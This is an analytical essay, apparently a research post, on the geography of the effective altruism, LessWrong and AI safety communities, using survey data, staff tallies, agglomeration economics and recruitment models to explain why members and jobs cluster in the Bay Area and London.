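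Members in different countries have much the same priorities. British respondents leaned towards longtermist causes, including AI risk, by about 0.18 points more than Americans did. The standard deviation was around 1 in each country, so a randomly chosen Briton would lean further that way than a randomly chosen American only about 55 per cent of the time.

### LessWrong's readers

The rationalist community is more American than effective altruism and much less British. The US and UK shares in the LessWrong census have stayed nearly the same for a decade, starting with *2014 Survey Results*.

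| Census | Respondents | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 54.7% | 7.7% |
| 2022 | 186 | 51.1% | 10.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 49.6% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 279 | 49.3% | 6.9% |

The British figure for 2022 stands out, but it represents only 20 people, and chance could move it by four or five percentage points either way. The American share has fallen by about five points since 2014, but the recent samples are much smaller.

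Britain is less prominent in LessWrong than in effective altruism. LessWrong's 2023 survey had fewer respondents from Britain than from either Canada or Germany, and its 2024 survey had 19 from Britain, 18 from Canada and 16 from Germany. The 2014 LessWrong census had just under three respondents per million people in the US and fewer than two in Britain, whereas the EA Survey had more per million in Britain than in the US. In the census, New Zealand and Finland had higher rates than both, but with only 20 respondents each.

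The difference fits the two communities' origins. Effective altruism's early organisations recruited in Britain, while a British reader who wanted to work with LessWrong's writers had to move to California.

### AI safety organisations and their staff

The best available figures for AI safety count jobs instead of members. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400. The author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

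The lists don't give organisations' locations, so the table below puts each of the 111 active entries in the country where its main office is generally known to be, and each university group in the country of its university. Organisations with staff spread over several countries, or with no well-known base, are in a separate row.

| Main office | Technical | Non-technical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
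| US | 355 | 167 | 522 | 48% |
| UK | 141 | 146 | 287 | 26% |
| Rest of Europe | 13 | 99 | 112 | 10% |
| China | 10 | 35 | 45 | 4% |
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Several countries or unclear | 75 | 42 | 117 | 11% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

About three-quarters of the jobs are at organisations based in the US or Britain, while just under half of EA Survey respondents are in those countries. Britain's share of jobs is about twice its share of respondents. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, accounts for a quarter of the British jobs, with 75 people across the two lists. The largest employer outside the two countries is also a public body, the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 people.

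Technical work is even more concentrated by city. At least 260 of the 604 technical jobs belong to organisations in the Bay Area, including Anthropic, the model-testing group METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Another 120 belong to organisations in London, chiefly the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two areas have more than three-fifths of the technical jobs but only about an eighth of EA Survey respondents. Someone who wants this kind of work therefore has far fewer cities to choose from than someone who wants to join a community. The comparison doesn't show that members moved to fill these jobs, because many of the people in them have nothing to do with effective altruism.

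A tally by main office is only a rough guide to where people work. It counts a DeepMind researcher in California under the UK and an Anthropic researcher in London under the US. The source list also places David Krueger's group of 15 at Cambridge, although he has since moved to Montreal.

The staff numbers are rough too. Two readers disputed the figures for the organisations they work at. One said the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had 18 technical staff, not 10. The other thought perhaps a quarter of the work at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 people, was relevant to the risks in question. Correcting both figures would barely change the national shares.

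Missing organisations are a more serious problem, because the list may miss more in some countries than in others. The Berkeley reader pointed out that the technical list leaves out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations. He also thought it missed a good deal of academic work by people who don't use the label. The American and British share would fall to half if the list had missed about 525 jobs elsewhere and none in those two countries. That is a lot, but a search for English-language websites with "AI safety" on them could miss a lot in China. It is safest to treat the tally as covering organisations that identify with the AI safety community. It probably overstates the two countries' share of all safety research.

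Of the 14 listed employers clearly based outside the US and Britain, only GoodAI in Prague was founded before 2020.

No similar count appears to have come out since, as of early October 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 per cent. If those rates had held for another year, the field would now have between 1,300 and 1,400 full-time-equivalent staff. That is only an extrapolation, and the author's 2022 model underestimated technical staff by a fifth within three years.

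## Why organisations and people keep gathering in the same cities

The founders settled in Oxford, London and the Bay Area largely for reasons of their own, but a researcher today has a simpler reason to move to Berkeley: so many of her colleagues are already there. Economists call this agglomeration: people and employers gather where others like them already are, because each gains from the others' presence. AI safety is a normal case. Using patent records, Moretti (2019) found in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* that ten cities had 70 per cent of America's computer science inventors in 2007. Inventors were more concentrated than in 1971, despite cheaper communication.

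### What people gain from being near each other

*Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) divides the gains from locating in the same city into sharing, matching and learning. Its example of sharing is an ice hockey rink, which has to be full size and refrigerated whether one person uses it or a thousand. Each extra user lowers the cost for the rest, until the ice gets crowded or the newest users live too far away. Similarly, a research group of three people needs a lecture room, or an administrator who understands visas, only some of the time, so it gains from sharing them with other groups nearby.

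Matching is mostly about jobs. Someone who specialises in testing models for deception might suit only five employers in the world. If two of them are in her city, she can specialise without depending on one employer, and she can change jobs without moving house. *The Economics of Urban Density* (Duranton and Puga, 2020) describes a German study which found that in denser cities, workers who earned more than their qualifications would predict were more likely to work for firms that paid unusually well. It also describes Swiss phone records in which people in dense areas were choosier about whom they talked to and found better matches, though they didn't talk to more people.

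Learning covers what colleagues pick up from each other, such as that a method has already failed twice in unpublished work. Moretti found that after inventors moved to larger clusters, each of their new patents cited more earlier patents, especially local ones, which suggests that they knew more about their neighbours' work. Chance meetings also seem to help. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov used phone locations to identify which Silicon Valley workers had crossed paths, and estimated that meetings substantially increased patent citations between their firms. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they tracked 425,000 phones through 218 million encounters in places such as coffee shops and doctors' waiting rooms.

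### How large the gains are

Economists agree more about the size of the total gain from clustering than about which mechanism produces it. Duranton and Puga give 0.04 as the consensus elasticity of productivity with respect to urban density, which means that a city 1 per cent denser is about 0.04 per cent more productive, and a city twice as dense is about 2.8 per cent more productive. Moretti finds a larger elasticity, 0.0662, between an inventor's yearly output of patents and the number of other inventors in her field and city. Doubling that number raises her output by 4.7 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises her output by about 16 per cent.

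Moretti followed 109,846 top inventors over time and found that when they moved to a larger cluster, their output rose after the move and not before it. This suggests that big clusters make people more productive, and don't only attract people who already were.

He also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors in 1996. Digital photography destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 Rochester's cluster had shrunk by about half relative to those of other cities. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became 20.6 per cent less productive, compared with similar inventors elsewhere. The general formula predicts a fall of less than 5 per cent for a cluster that halves. Either the collapse did other damage to the city or the formula understates what people lose when a dominant employer fails. If the formula does understate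 the loss, a field with a few large employers could be hurt more than it predicts when one of them fails.

The pattern for pay is similar. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2025) found in *Location, Location, Location* that workers' own skills explain about half of the differences in earnings between places in the US, and that higher housing costs at least cancel out the extra pay that comes from the place itself. People who move between countries seem to gain more. For *The Global Value of Cities*, Bhalothia, Engelstad and colleagues (2025) used job histories from 513 million online profiles, with salaries estimated from details such as job title, employer and location. In their preliminary results, people who moved between countries gained 93 per cent of the pay gap between the two cities, compared with 45 to 73 per cent for people who moved within a country. So an engineer from Bangalore may have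 a strong financial reason to move to San Francisco, while one from Ohio may have none after paying the rent. The engineer from Ohio might still move to do better research, a benefit that higher rent wouldn't offset.

Duranton and Puga report that about half of the productivity gain from working in a dense city arrives at once and lasts only while a person works there. The other half builds up over years of experience, and workers keep it when they leave. People who start with more ability gain more of this lasting part.

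Nobody has measured any of this for AI safety. Bay Area safety organisations had roughly 260 technical staff in 2025. If safety researchers gained as much as inventors do from having more colleagues nearby, one who moved there from a city with 10 colleagues would produce about 24 per cent more. The true gain could be smaller, because much of the field's argument happens on public forums, or larger, because the field is young and much of what its members know isn't written down.

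### Shared offices

The communities have built shared facilities of their own, comparable to the ice rink. Constellation, a non-profit in Berkeley, runs a research centre for people who work on AI safety. The centre fills five floors of a downtown office building, according to the job advert *Site Operations Lead*, and has over 200 users a week from dozens of organisations, according to another advert, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. The research organisation FAR.AI runs a second Berkeley office, FAR.Labs, which has more than 40 people, according to its advert for a *Co-working Space Manager*.

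London's equivalent is the London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, which opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Apollo Research, the small research company Leap Labs and several training programmes among the early tenants. Residents could use desks at any hour and got lunch and dinner, help with immigration and housing, and regular talks. LISA also planned to act as the legal employer of researchers who had a grant but no organisation, so they would not each have to set up a charity. It charged long-term residents rates that depended on their circumstances.

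The head of Leap Labs says in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that she met her first full-time research hire in the office, where the hire had come through ARENA, a technical training course. She adds that members often refer each other to people in government and at other labs. Testimonials usually come from satisfied tenants, but the hire is a specific example of matching that would have been less likely if Leap Labs had rented an office on its own.

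Better evidence about offices comes from *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, which studied 251 start-ups at a large American technology hub. The hub assigned rooms at random, so friends couldn't arrange to be neighbours. Firms were more likely to adopt a web technology if a firm close by already used it, and socialising appeared to be the main reason. Two firms more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than firms on different floors. If AI safety researchers behave in the same way, most people on Constellation's five floors sit too far apart to influence each other, and its shared meals may do more good than its desks. Constellation employs an executive chef, and the head of the research group Epoch AI praises the conversation at lunch in one of the endorsements that Constellation publishes.

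### Companies, governments and funders

An office is more useful if the people its members want to influence are a short train ride away. Fox and colleagues wrote their announcement after LISA had been running for a while. The first advantage of London they listed was that it was the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI companies. They also cited the British government, which had by then hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the body that became the AI Security Institute. Policymakers and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Apollo became a partner of the institute, which also hired some of LISA's residents. LASR Labs, a research programme whose participants work at LISA, lists the institute, Apollo and Coefficient Giving among the employers of its former participants.

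In Berkeley, Constellation helps to run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff have come from much the same network. Nicole Ross, its interim chief executive, previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, and one of the two people who lead its research programmes came from the AI Security Institute. Henry Sleight, who sat on LISA's first advisory board and built up the London branch of the fellowship programme MATS, now works for Constellation. Moves like his spread knowledge between the hubs and make it easier to hear of an opening in one of them than in a city with neither office.

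The Bay Area's large share of AI safety work is better explained by the few companies that build the most advanced models than by the AI industry in general, which is too spread out to account for it. The presence of other safety researchers probably explains much of the rest. Bay Area organisations had almost three-quarters of the technical jobs at American safety organisations in the 2025 tally. An older map by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put only 27 per cent of American AI professionals in San Francisco, with 13 per cent in New York and 9 per cent in Seattle.

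### Why a new hub is hard to start

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these gains can hold back a new hub. Suppose each colleague in a hub is worth $50 a year to a newcomer, in better work and better company, and moving there costs him the equivalent of $20,000 a year, counting rent, flights home and the friends he leaves behind. He gains from moving only if the hub has more than 400 colleagues. Someone whose moving cost is $60,000 a year needs more than 1,200.

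Suppose 500 people scattered across America would all like to live near each other in Denver, and moving would cost each of them $20,000. If they all moved, each would gain nearly $25,000 a year and come out almost $5,000 ahead in the first year. But the first to arrive pays $20,000 and has no colleagues there. The hundredth finds 99 colleagues, worth less than $5,000 a year, and still loses more than $15,000 in the first year. All 500 therefore stay where they are unless they can agree to move together or expect the others to follow.

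A rich donor could start a new hub by paying the first people to move there. The first arrival would need $20,000, the second $50 less, and so on down to almost nothing for the four-hundredth, for a total of about $4 million. After that the hub would grow without help, because each arrival makes it worth more to the next person. An employer with 400 staff could achieve the same by moving them all at once, but few safety organisations are close to that size.

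The new hub also has to compete with the old ones. A newcomer who has to move anyway gives up $35,000 a year by choosing a city with 300 colleagues over one with 1,000, so the smaller city has to be cheaper or more pleasant by that much. People who leave an expensive hub often scatter to ten cities instead of going to one, which makes it harder to establish a new hub.

Moving costs also affect who ends up in the hub. Moving might cost $20,000 for a 23-year-old graduate who rents a room, and $60,000 for a 41-year-old engineer with two children at school and a husband who works locally. If a hub of 1,000 people is worth $50,000 a year to each of them, the graduate moves and the engineer doesn't, even if she is equally able and equally worried about AI. A visitor who sees few people in their forties at the hub could easily conclude, wrongly, that people of that age don't care about AI.

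Some people are undecided about moving to a hub. In *One hub or many*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader building a career in scientific research says he avoids the Bay Area because of its living costs, fires, ratio of men to women and California's legal system. He says the online forum meets his needs well enough, but he may end up moving to the Bay Area anyway.

The straight-line model underestimates small hubs, because in reality each extra colleague adds less as a hub grows. By Moretti's formula, going from 10 colleagues to 100 raises a person's output by the same percentage as going from 100 to 1,000. A small office can therefore be very useful to people who already live nearby, although someone free to live anywhere still does better in the larger hub.

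### Whether to build more hubs

Seattle, Los Angeles, Denver, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal all have many technology workers, and supporters of new hubs argue that each should have an AI safety office. These offices could house new organisations, independent researchers, remote staff and student groups, and hold events for people who are curious about the field. LISA already does some of this in London. For *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening of short talks and arranged introductions, it gave priority to professionals who didn't yet work in AI safety.

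Founders who can't move and people in the middle of their careers would gain most from a local office. The 41-year-old engineer might live in Denver, where joining one would cost her only a bus fare. Even 50 colleagues, worth $2,500 a year in the model, would be enough to bring her in. She has managed a team and shipped a product, which might be the experience a field full of recent graduates needs.

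One alternative is to visit an existing hub and then go home. An EA Forum post, *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, argues that most people overestimate how much they benefit from living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months, and that conferences and occasional visits can keep them in touch. Constellation has funded fellowships of three to six months for researchers who want roughly this kind of temporary stay. But if safety research is like other work, half of the gain from a dense city takes years to build up, so one short stay would miss much of it. Going away for three months is also hardest for people with children at school.

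A reply to the post, from someone who lived in London for many years, raises a different difficulty: people want to be there anyway for the friends, the connections and the large dating pool. For someone like that, these benefits offset some of the rent and could even outweigh it. A new hub in a dull, cheap city would therefore struggle to attract him, however good the office. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs*, another Forum post, accordingly recommends places with a large university or a start-up scene.

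Supporters also hope that more hubs would mean less groupthink. They point out that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and argue with each other, which improves the work of both. *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between* summarises an older study in which the Brookings Institution warned of groupthink in the American AI industry, when the Bay Area had a quarter of the industry's papers, patents and companies. Distance alone may not produce much disagreement, though, because the staff of a new office may well bring the same opinions with them if they trained in Berkeley, read the same forum and depend on the same funder.

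The first argument against new hubs is that they are expensive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended £1,268,000 for LISA in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025), and two other grants bring the total to about £2.5 million. That would employ 25 researchers for a year, at an assumed £100,000 each. Supporters answer that the field is shorter of good people than of money, and that an office can recover part of its costs from tenants.

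That answer strengthens the second argument, because someone who can find a building, choose the tenants and keep thirty opinionated researchers on good terms could probably also run a fellowship or start an organisation. The best reply is that many such organisers already live in the city and wouldn't leave. A local group can also start with a few rented desks and take a whole floor only when the desks are full, so the organiser can find out whether anyone will come before committing several years.

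The most serious objection to a new hub is that it might pull people away from places where they would do more. Moretti estimated that if America's inventors were spread evenly across its cities, computer scientists in Memphis would produce 23 per cent more and those in the Bay Area 22.5 per cent less, and the country as a whole would produce 11 per cent fewer patents.

No one proposes to spread AI safety researchers evenly, so suppose instead that a new hub draws 100 people away from an old one of 1,000. By Moretti's formula, each of the 900 who stay produces 0.7 per cent less and each of the 100 who leave produces 14 per cent less. The total loss is about the work of 20 people in the old hub. The new hub makes up for this if it also recruits about 22 equally productive people who would otherwise have worked on something else. That seems achievable for an office full of local engineers,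 but not for one full of people who left Berkeley for more living space. If the losses were closer to those in Rochester, the hub would need several times as many recruits.

Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether an existing hub meets that standard. LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it selects people who want to join a safety team within a year, and many of them might have done so from another city. As with fellowships, a better test would be to find out what happened to applicants an office turned away.

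A funder could learn more when choosing between two cities. Duranton and Puga describe a study that compared American counties that had won a large new factory with the runners-up for the same factory. The same method would work for Seattle and Denver, for example, if the funder wrote down the names of interested people in both cities before deciding. Suppose Seattle gets the office. If, three years later, many more of Seattle's engineers than Denver's have joined the field, and few of the tenants came from Berkeley or London, the supporters are right. If engineers in both cities have joined at the same rate, and half the desks belong to people who used to work at Constellation, the money would have done more good in Berkeley.

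## How people first hear of the communities

A new AI safety office in Seattle can help only people who have already heard of AI safety. How people first hear of a community affects where it grows, because people pass ideas on mostly to friends who live nearby, while a website can reach anyone who reads its language. Since 2014, respondents to the EA Survey have reported where they first heard of effective altruism. LessWrong and AI safety have no comparable record.

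In 2024, 17.9 per cent of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation, and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. The earlier figures below come from Rethink Priorities' 2019 data, its *EA Survey 2020* and its *EA Survey 2022*.

| First heard through | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
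| Personal contact | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | about 11% | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

In 2024, about 8 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, up from 5.2 per cent in 2019, and about 7 per cent through a podcast. LessWrong has become a minor route into the movement, named by 39.1 per cent of respondents in 2014, 9.6 per cent in 2019 and 6 or 7 per cent in 2024. It could still be a major route into AI safety, which the survey question doesn't cover.

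These percentages include people who joined ten years ago, so a new route takes years to show up in them, but it shows up sooner in newcomers' answers. Among people who got involved in 2020, 15.2 per cent had first heard through a podcast, mostly Sam Harris's. Harris, an American writer, interviewed MacAskill that year and publicly took the Giving What We Can pledge. Podcasts have since become less important among new members, while 24.6 per cent of the newest group in the 2024 survey came through 80,000 Hours.

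80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten both send their readers to the survey, which inflates the share of respondents who first heard of the movement through them. In 2024, 18.5 per cent of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers its share of first encounters from 15.8 per cent to 11.5 per cent. This overcorrects, because people who found the movement through 80,000 Hours are also likely to hear of the survey there, so the true figure is probably between the two.

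Astral Codex Ten's share rose from 4.4 per cent in 2022 to 8.4 per cent in 2024, but it is only 4.6 per cent without the people who came from the blog's link, so the apparent rise may just reflect how many of its readers saw the link. More blog readers in the sample would also lower every other route's share, but this can't explain the whole fall in personal contact. Even if nobody who came from the link had first heard through personal contact, leaving them out would raise the 2024 figure for that route only to about 21 per cent, below the 22.6 per cent of 2022.

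### How much of it is outreach

The survey team read 1,196 written answers from 2024 and judged that 55.2 per cent of first encounters involved outreach. In 31.2 per cent of cases, members had actively promoted the movement, for example with an advertisement, a student group or a talk. In another 24 per cent, the respondent had found something members had made, perhaps by searching for "effective careers". The remaining 44.8 per cent involved no outreach; for example, a friend mentioned the subject or a newspaper unconnected to the movement covered it.

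These figures depend a lot on how one classifies friends. A member who talks her flatmate into giving to malaria charities probably thinks she is doing outreach, but the survey team counted such conversations as neither kind. Counting them would raise the total to about 70 per cent.

The routes also overlap. In 2019, 17 per cent of the people who explained how they had found 80,000 Hours mentioned someone they knew, such as a friend who sent them a link, and 23 per cent had found it through their own search. One philosophy student first came across the movement at an EA Global conference that a friend had suggested she attend. In a survey that allows only one answer, she could name the conference or the friend, but not both.

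Open Philanthropy surveyed a narrower group in more detail in autumn 2020. Most of the roughly 200 people surveyed worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so, and Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew most of them. The median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or a related idea at 20. Another person had played some part in the first encounter in 79 of 217 cases (36 per cent), although a friend or relative was central in only about a quarter. No recruiter came up more than twice, so these introductions didn't depend on a few persuasive people.

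No survey has tracked over time how people first hear of AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, many now first hear of it from public projects such as the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the video channel AI in Context, or *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. People who joined earlier often focused on other causes first. In earlier EA Surveys, about 60 per cent of those who prioritised longtermist causes had previously prioritised something else.

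Fewer people may take that longer route, because 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work on the risks of advanced AI. One EA Forum reader worried that people searching for an ethical career would find only articles about AI and leave, including some who would have been drawn in by the case for malaria nets and might later have come round to working on AI. An 80,000 Hours staff member guessed that the organisation would bring somewhat fewer people into effective altruism. The survey team expected a fall of less than 30 per cent by its next full survey, partly because about half of the people who come through 80,000 Hours find it without active promotion. There are no results yet to test that prediction.

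### Who hears from friends and who from websites

In the 2024 survey, women were more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact (about a quarter, compared with 15 per cent of men). When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 52.2 per cent of women and 43.3 per cent of men chose personal contact. Men were more likely to have first heard through Astral Codex Ten (9.9 per cent, against 3.4 per cent of women), LessWrong (7.7 against 3.6) or a podcast (8.3 against 4.4).

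The most likely reason is that these outlets have mostly male audiences. In 2019 Rethink Priorities found that women made up 15 per cent of respondents who had come through LessWrong, close to their 16 per cent share of LessWrong's 2016 census. Only 11 per cent of those who had come through podcasts were women. But these routes don't explain why most members are men, because excluding everyone who came through LessWrong, Slate Star Codex or a podcast would have raised women's share of the 2019 sample only to 31 per cent.

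Living in a town with no members may therefore be a bigger obstacle for women than for men, since women are more likely to hear of the movement from a friend. A man there can still come across it on a podcast he already listens to. A woman might instead find it through 80,000 Hours, which introduced 19.5 per cent of women and 14.3 per cent of men.

Non-White respondents were more likely than White respondents to have first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours (22.4 per cent against 13.4). They were also more likely to say that 80,000 Hours (65 per cent against 58.4), the EA Forum (25.4 against 16.1) and the movement's online courses (12 against 5.8) were important for getting involved.

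The difference in who uses 80,000 Hours is fairly consistent, since it also appeared in the 2019 and 2022 surveys. The preference for other online routes is less certain. In *EA Survey 2022*, non-White respondents were more likely to credit local groups and conferences, which are in-person routes. With so many comparisons, a few will also look significant by chance. The categories are also based on race, not location, so they group an Indian student in Delhi with a Londoner of Indian descent who lives with an EA group organiser.

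A simple calculation makes a stronger case for the importance of online channels. London had about 15 survey respondents per million people in 2024. If, for illustration, there were ten members for every respondent and everyone knew 500 people chosen at random from the area where they live, about one Londoner in 13 would know a member, compared with about one person in 9,000 across Brazil, China, India and the Philippines. Friendships aren't random, so philosophy graduates in both Delhi and London are more likely to know a member than these figures suggest. Still, few people in those four countries can hear of the movement from a friend until a website, book or video has reached somebody near them.

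Friends seem to matter more for how involved people become than for how they first hear of the movement. Among respondents in the top two levels of engagement, 60.9 per cent said personal contact had been important for getting involved, compared with 26.5 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap must exist because people who spend years in the movement make friends there. Still, people who learn about it only from a website may well never do more than read.

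### Universities

The university that most respondents had attended in 2024 was Oxford (4.7 per cent), followed by Cambridge (3.5) and Harvard (2.4). Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had been to one in the world's top 25, and almost 80 per cent to one in the top 200. Many people named more than one, which makes it more likely that at least one is highly ranked.

People known to a major funder are much more likely to have attended a famous university. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 44 per cent had done so as undergraduates. The undergraduate figure in the 2019 EA Survey was about 15 per cent. How Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite probably explains part of the difference. Oxford was also popular for graduate study, most likely because the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities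 Institute were there.

Members may have put most of their early effort into groups at famous universities, but that would be only a partial explanation. Only about 8 per cent of respondents first heard of the movement through any local or university group. Even if all of them had attended a top-25 university, they would make up no more than about a third of the respondents who did. Groups have more influence later on, and 30.6 per cent of respondents called one important for getting involved. 80,000 Hours says student groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team could bring in many more students, but warns that they easily collapse without strong organisers.

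English probably contributes as well. Most universities in a typical top 25 teach in English, so a movement whose members mostly studied in English-speaking countries would include a fair number of graduates of those universities even if it had no interest in prestige. Highly ranked universities elsewhere had somewhat fewer respondents than their rank would suggest, possibly because of language or because members started fewer groups there.

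In the Open Philanthropy survey, MIT supplied about twice as many respondents per undergraduate as Oxford and Cambridge did. Language can't explain this difference, because all three universities are in English-speaking countries. Outreach doesn't obviously explain it either, since effective altruism started in Oxford and had years of outreach there. Perhaps the ideas appeal more to people with technical interests, since 68 per cent of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45 per cent of Harvard undergraduates.

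But Yale, which is not mainly a technical university, had about the same rate as MIT, and Stanford's was no higher than Oxford's. MIT's share was also only about 15 people, and an American funder had invited mostly people it knew to take the survey. Interest very likely affects which students at a university join. The figures can't show whether outreach or language had more effect on which universities had members at all.

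### English as a filter

Someone who reads English well enough to follow an article may still find it hard to argue on a forum or impress an employer. *The privilege of native English speakers*, an EA Forum post, claims that native English-speaking cultures are overrepresented on the forum, among grant-makers and in research institutes. It suggests this is partly because the founders came from those cultures and partly because native speakers find it easier to read the material, meet people and advance.

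One reader described having to manage English, the movement's jargon and the argument at once, often while disagreeing with someone who only had to think about the argument. Even a person with a good objection can come away feeling like a fraud. Native speakers have to learn the jargon too, but they can usually guess a new term's meaning from the ordinary words in it, and they aren't translating the rest of the sentence at the same time.

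In the 2022 data, northern and western Europe had roughly as many members per person as Britain and America, which suggests that being a native English speaker is not the most important factor. A commenter on *Number of EAs per capita by country* found that GDP per head predicted most of the variation between countries, with Estonia a clear exception. The calculation excluded countries with too few respondents to appear in the published figures. Income could also be a proxy for language, because people in many of Europe's richest countries speak excellent English.

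The language barrier may depend less on someone's first language than on how well they learned English, which depends on their schooling and their country's wealth. A software engineer in Amsterdam who used English textbooks at university can read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, almost as easily as an American can. An equally able engineer in Recife may never have needed English except to read programming manuals.

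Part of the advantage of English may be a head start that later communities can make up. Rethink Priorities notes that four of the five countries with the oldest respondents in 2024 are mainly English-speaking, and the fifth, the Netherlands, ranks near the top of the world for English as a second language. People in these countries could read the early material as soon as it came out, so their communities have had longer to age.

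Material in languages other than English also brings people in. Rethink Priorities reports that of the 17 respondents who wrote in 2020 that they had first heard of effective altruism on YouTube, nine named the French channels Mr. Phi and Science4All and two named a Polish channel. These numbers are tiny, but they are notable because the movement's own videos and talks were mostly in English.

Another Forum post, *If EA wants to gain relevance we need to expand ourselves*, argues that translations would reach people now excluded by language, and that the movement may be overlooking problems because it can't discuss them with the people who know them best. Rose and Waldmann (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, invited part-time translators to apply for funding. Open Philanthropy made around 40 such grants, then ended the scheme in November 2023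 and asked for full-time projects instead. Someone who reads a translated article still has nobody nearby to discuss it with, and the next article may exist only in English.

### Why fewer Americans and Britons belong to local groups

A local group can give people someone to talk to, but the countries with the most community members have some of the lowest rates of local group membership. Only about a quarter of American and British respondents belonged to a local group in 2024, far below the rate in many other countries. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* had already found particularly high membership in continental Europe.

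In a small community, the local group may include nearly everyone. If 30 of a city's 50 members go to meetings, its attendance rate is 60 per cent. London's rate would be only 20 per cent if 200 of 1,000 members went, even though its groups would have more than six times as many people. The actual sample had about 157 American group members, four times the total number of Estonian respondents.

Americans and Britons also have more ways to take part. Someone in San Francisco who works at an AI safety organisation, lives with other members of the community and reads the EA Forum has little reason to attend a discussion evening as well. The rate of group membership was especially low in the Bay Area for a large hub, and it was low in London too. Many people in these hubs have also been members of the community for a long time, and may have attended a group as students, before they had jobs and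 children. Group membership also depends on how much effort organisers put into their groups.

In both countries, the share of respondents who called a group important has fallen since 2022, when it was about 34 per cent. Groups may have become less active, or the survey may have reached more people who were never interested in them. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten probably explain part of the fall, since leaving out those who reached the 2024 survey from the blog raises the share among all respondents from 30.6 to 33.4 per cent. In earlier surveys, people who came through rationalist links were much more likely than average to be American.

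A local group is easier to replace in London than in a city where it is the only one. Newcomers in London can still meet members at a talk, at a shared office or through work if a group's organiser moves away. When the only organiser in a smaller city moves to London, newcomers there can only read websites on their own.

### How far friends can keep a community in one place

If people mostly heard of effective altruism from members in their own country, its membership might stay in the US and Britain simply because it started there. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be:

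s(next) = h·s + (1 − h)·b

Here s is the share of members who live in the US or Britain, h is the share of each new generation that existing members recruit, and b is the American and British share of all other recruits, such as people who found a website. The model's assumptions are that each generation replaces the last and that members in every country recruit equally well, but only in their own country.

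If s starts at its 2024 figure of 48 per cent, h is 0.4 and b is 30 per cent, members' recruits contribute 0.4 × 48, or 19.2 points, and everyone else contributes 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. The new share is therefore about 37 per cent, falling to about 33 per cent in the next generation and 31 per cent in the one after that. The gap between s and b shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size with each generation.

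The value of 0.4 for h is probably on the high side. Open Philanthropy found that another person had played a part in 36 per cent of first encounters, and only about 26 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named a personal contact or a group. But a much higher value would only slow the fall in the American and British share. If members recruited 80 per cent of newcomers, that share would still be about 39 per cent after three generations, but it would keep falling towards 30. Recruiting through friends can delay a community's spread to other countries, but can't prevent it unless members recruit every newcomer.

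If only a tenth of members are replaced each year, with the same h and b, the share falls from 55 per cent in 2019 to 48 per cent in 2024, exactly as it did in the surveys. But many other combinations of values would fit just as well, and the surveys suggest that the decline has slowed since 2022 by more than the model predicts.

The value of b matters most, but it is a guess, because nobody seems to have published where the people who came through each route live. If half of those who find the movement through websites, books and blogs are American or British, their share of the membership will stay near half, however few people hear of it from friends. A popular American blog could even make the membership more American. On the other hand, members outside the two countries may recruit faster. If each brought in twice as many friends as an American or British member did, the share would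 drop to 31 per cent in the first generation instead of 37.

Migration could prevent most of the fall. In 2024 roughly one in seven respondents who came from outside the US and Britain lived in one of them. If the same fraction of each new generation's recruits from elsewhere moved there after joining, the two countries' share would drop only to 46 per cent in the first generation and settle at about 45. That is 15 points higher than their share of the people who joined without a member's help, which was 30 per cent. The migrants themselves would account for about 9 of those points. The other 6 would come from recruiting through friends, because members who move to London or Berkeley find their next recruits there instead of at home. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because some of the real migrants probably moved as students and heard of the movement only after they arrived.

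## Training programmes, visas and the cost of moving

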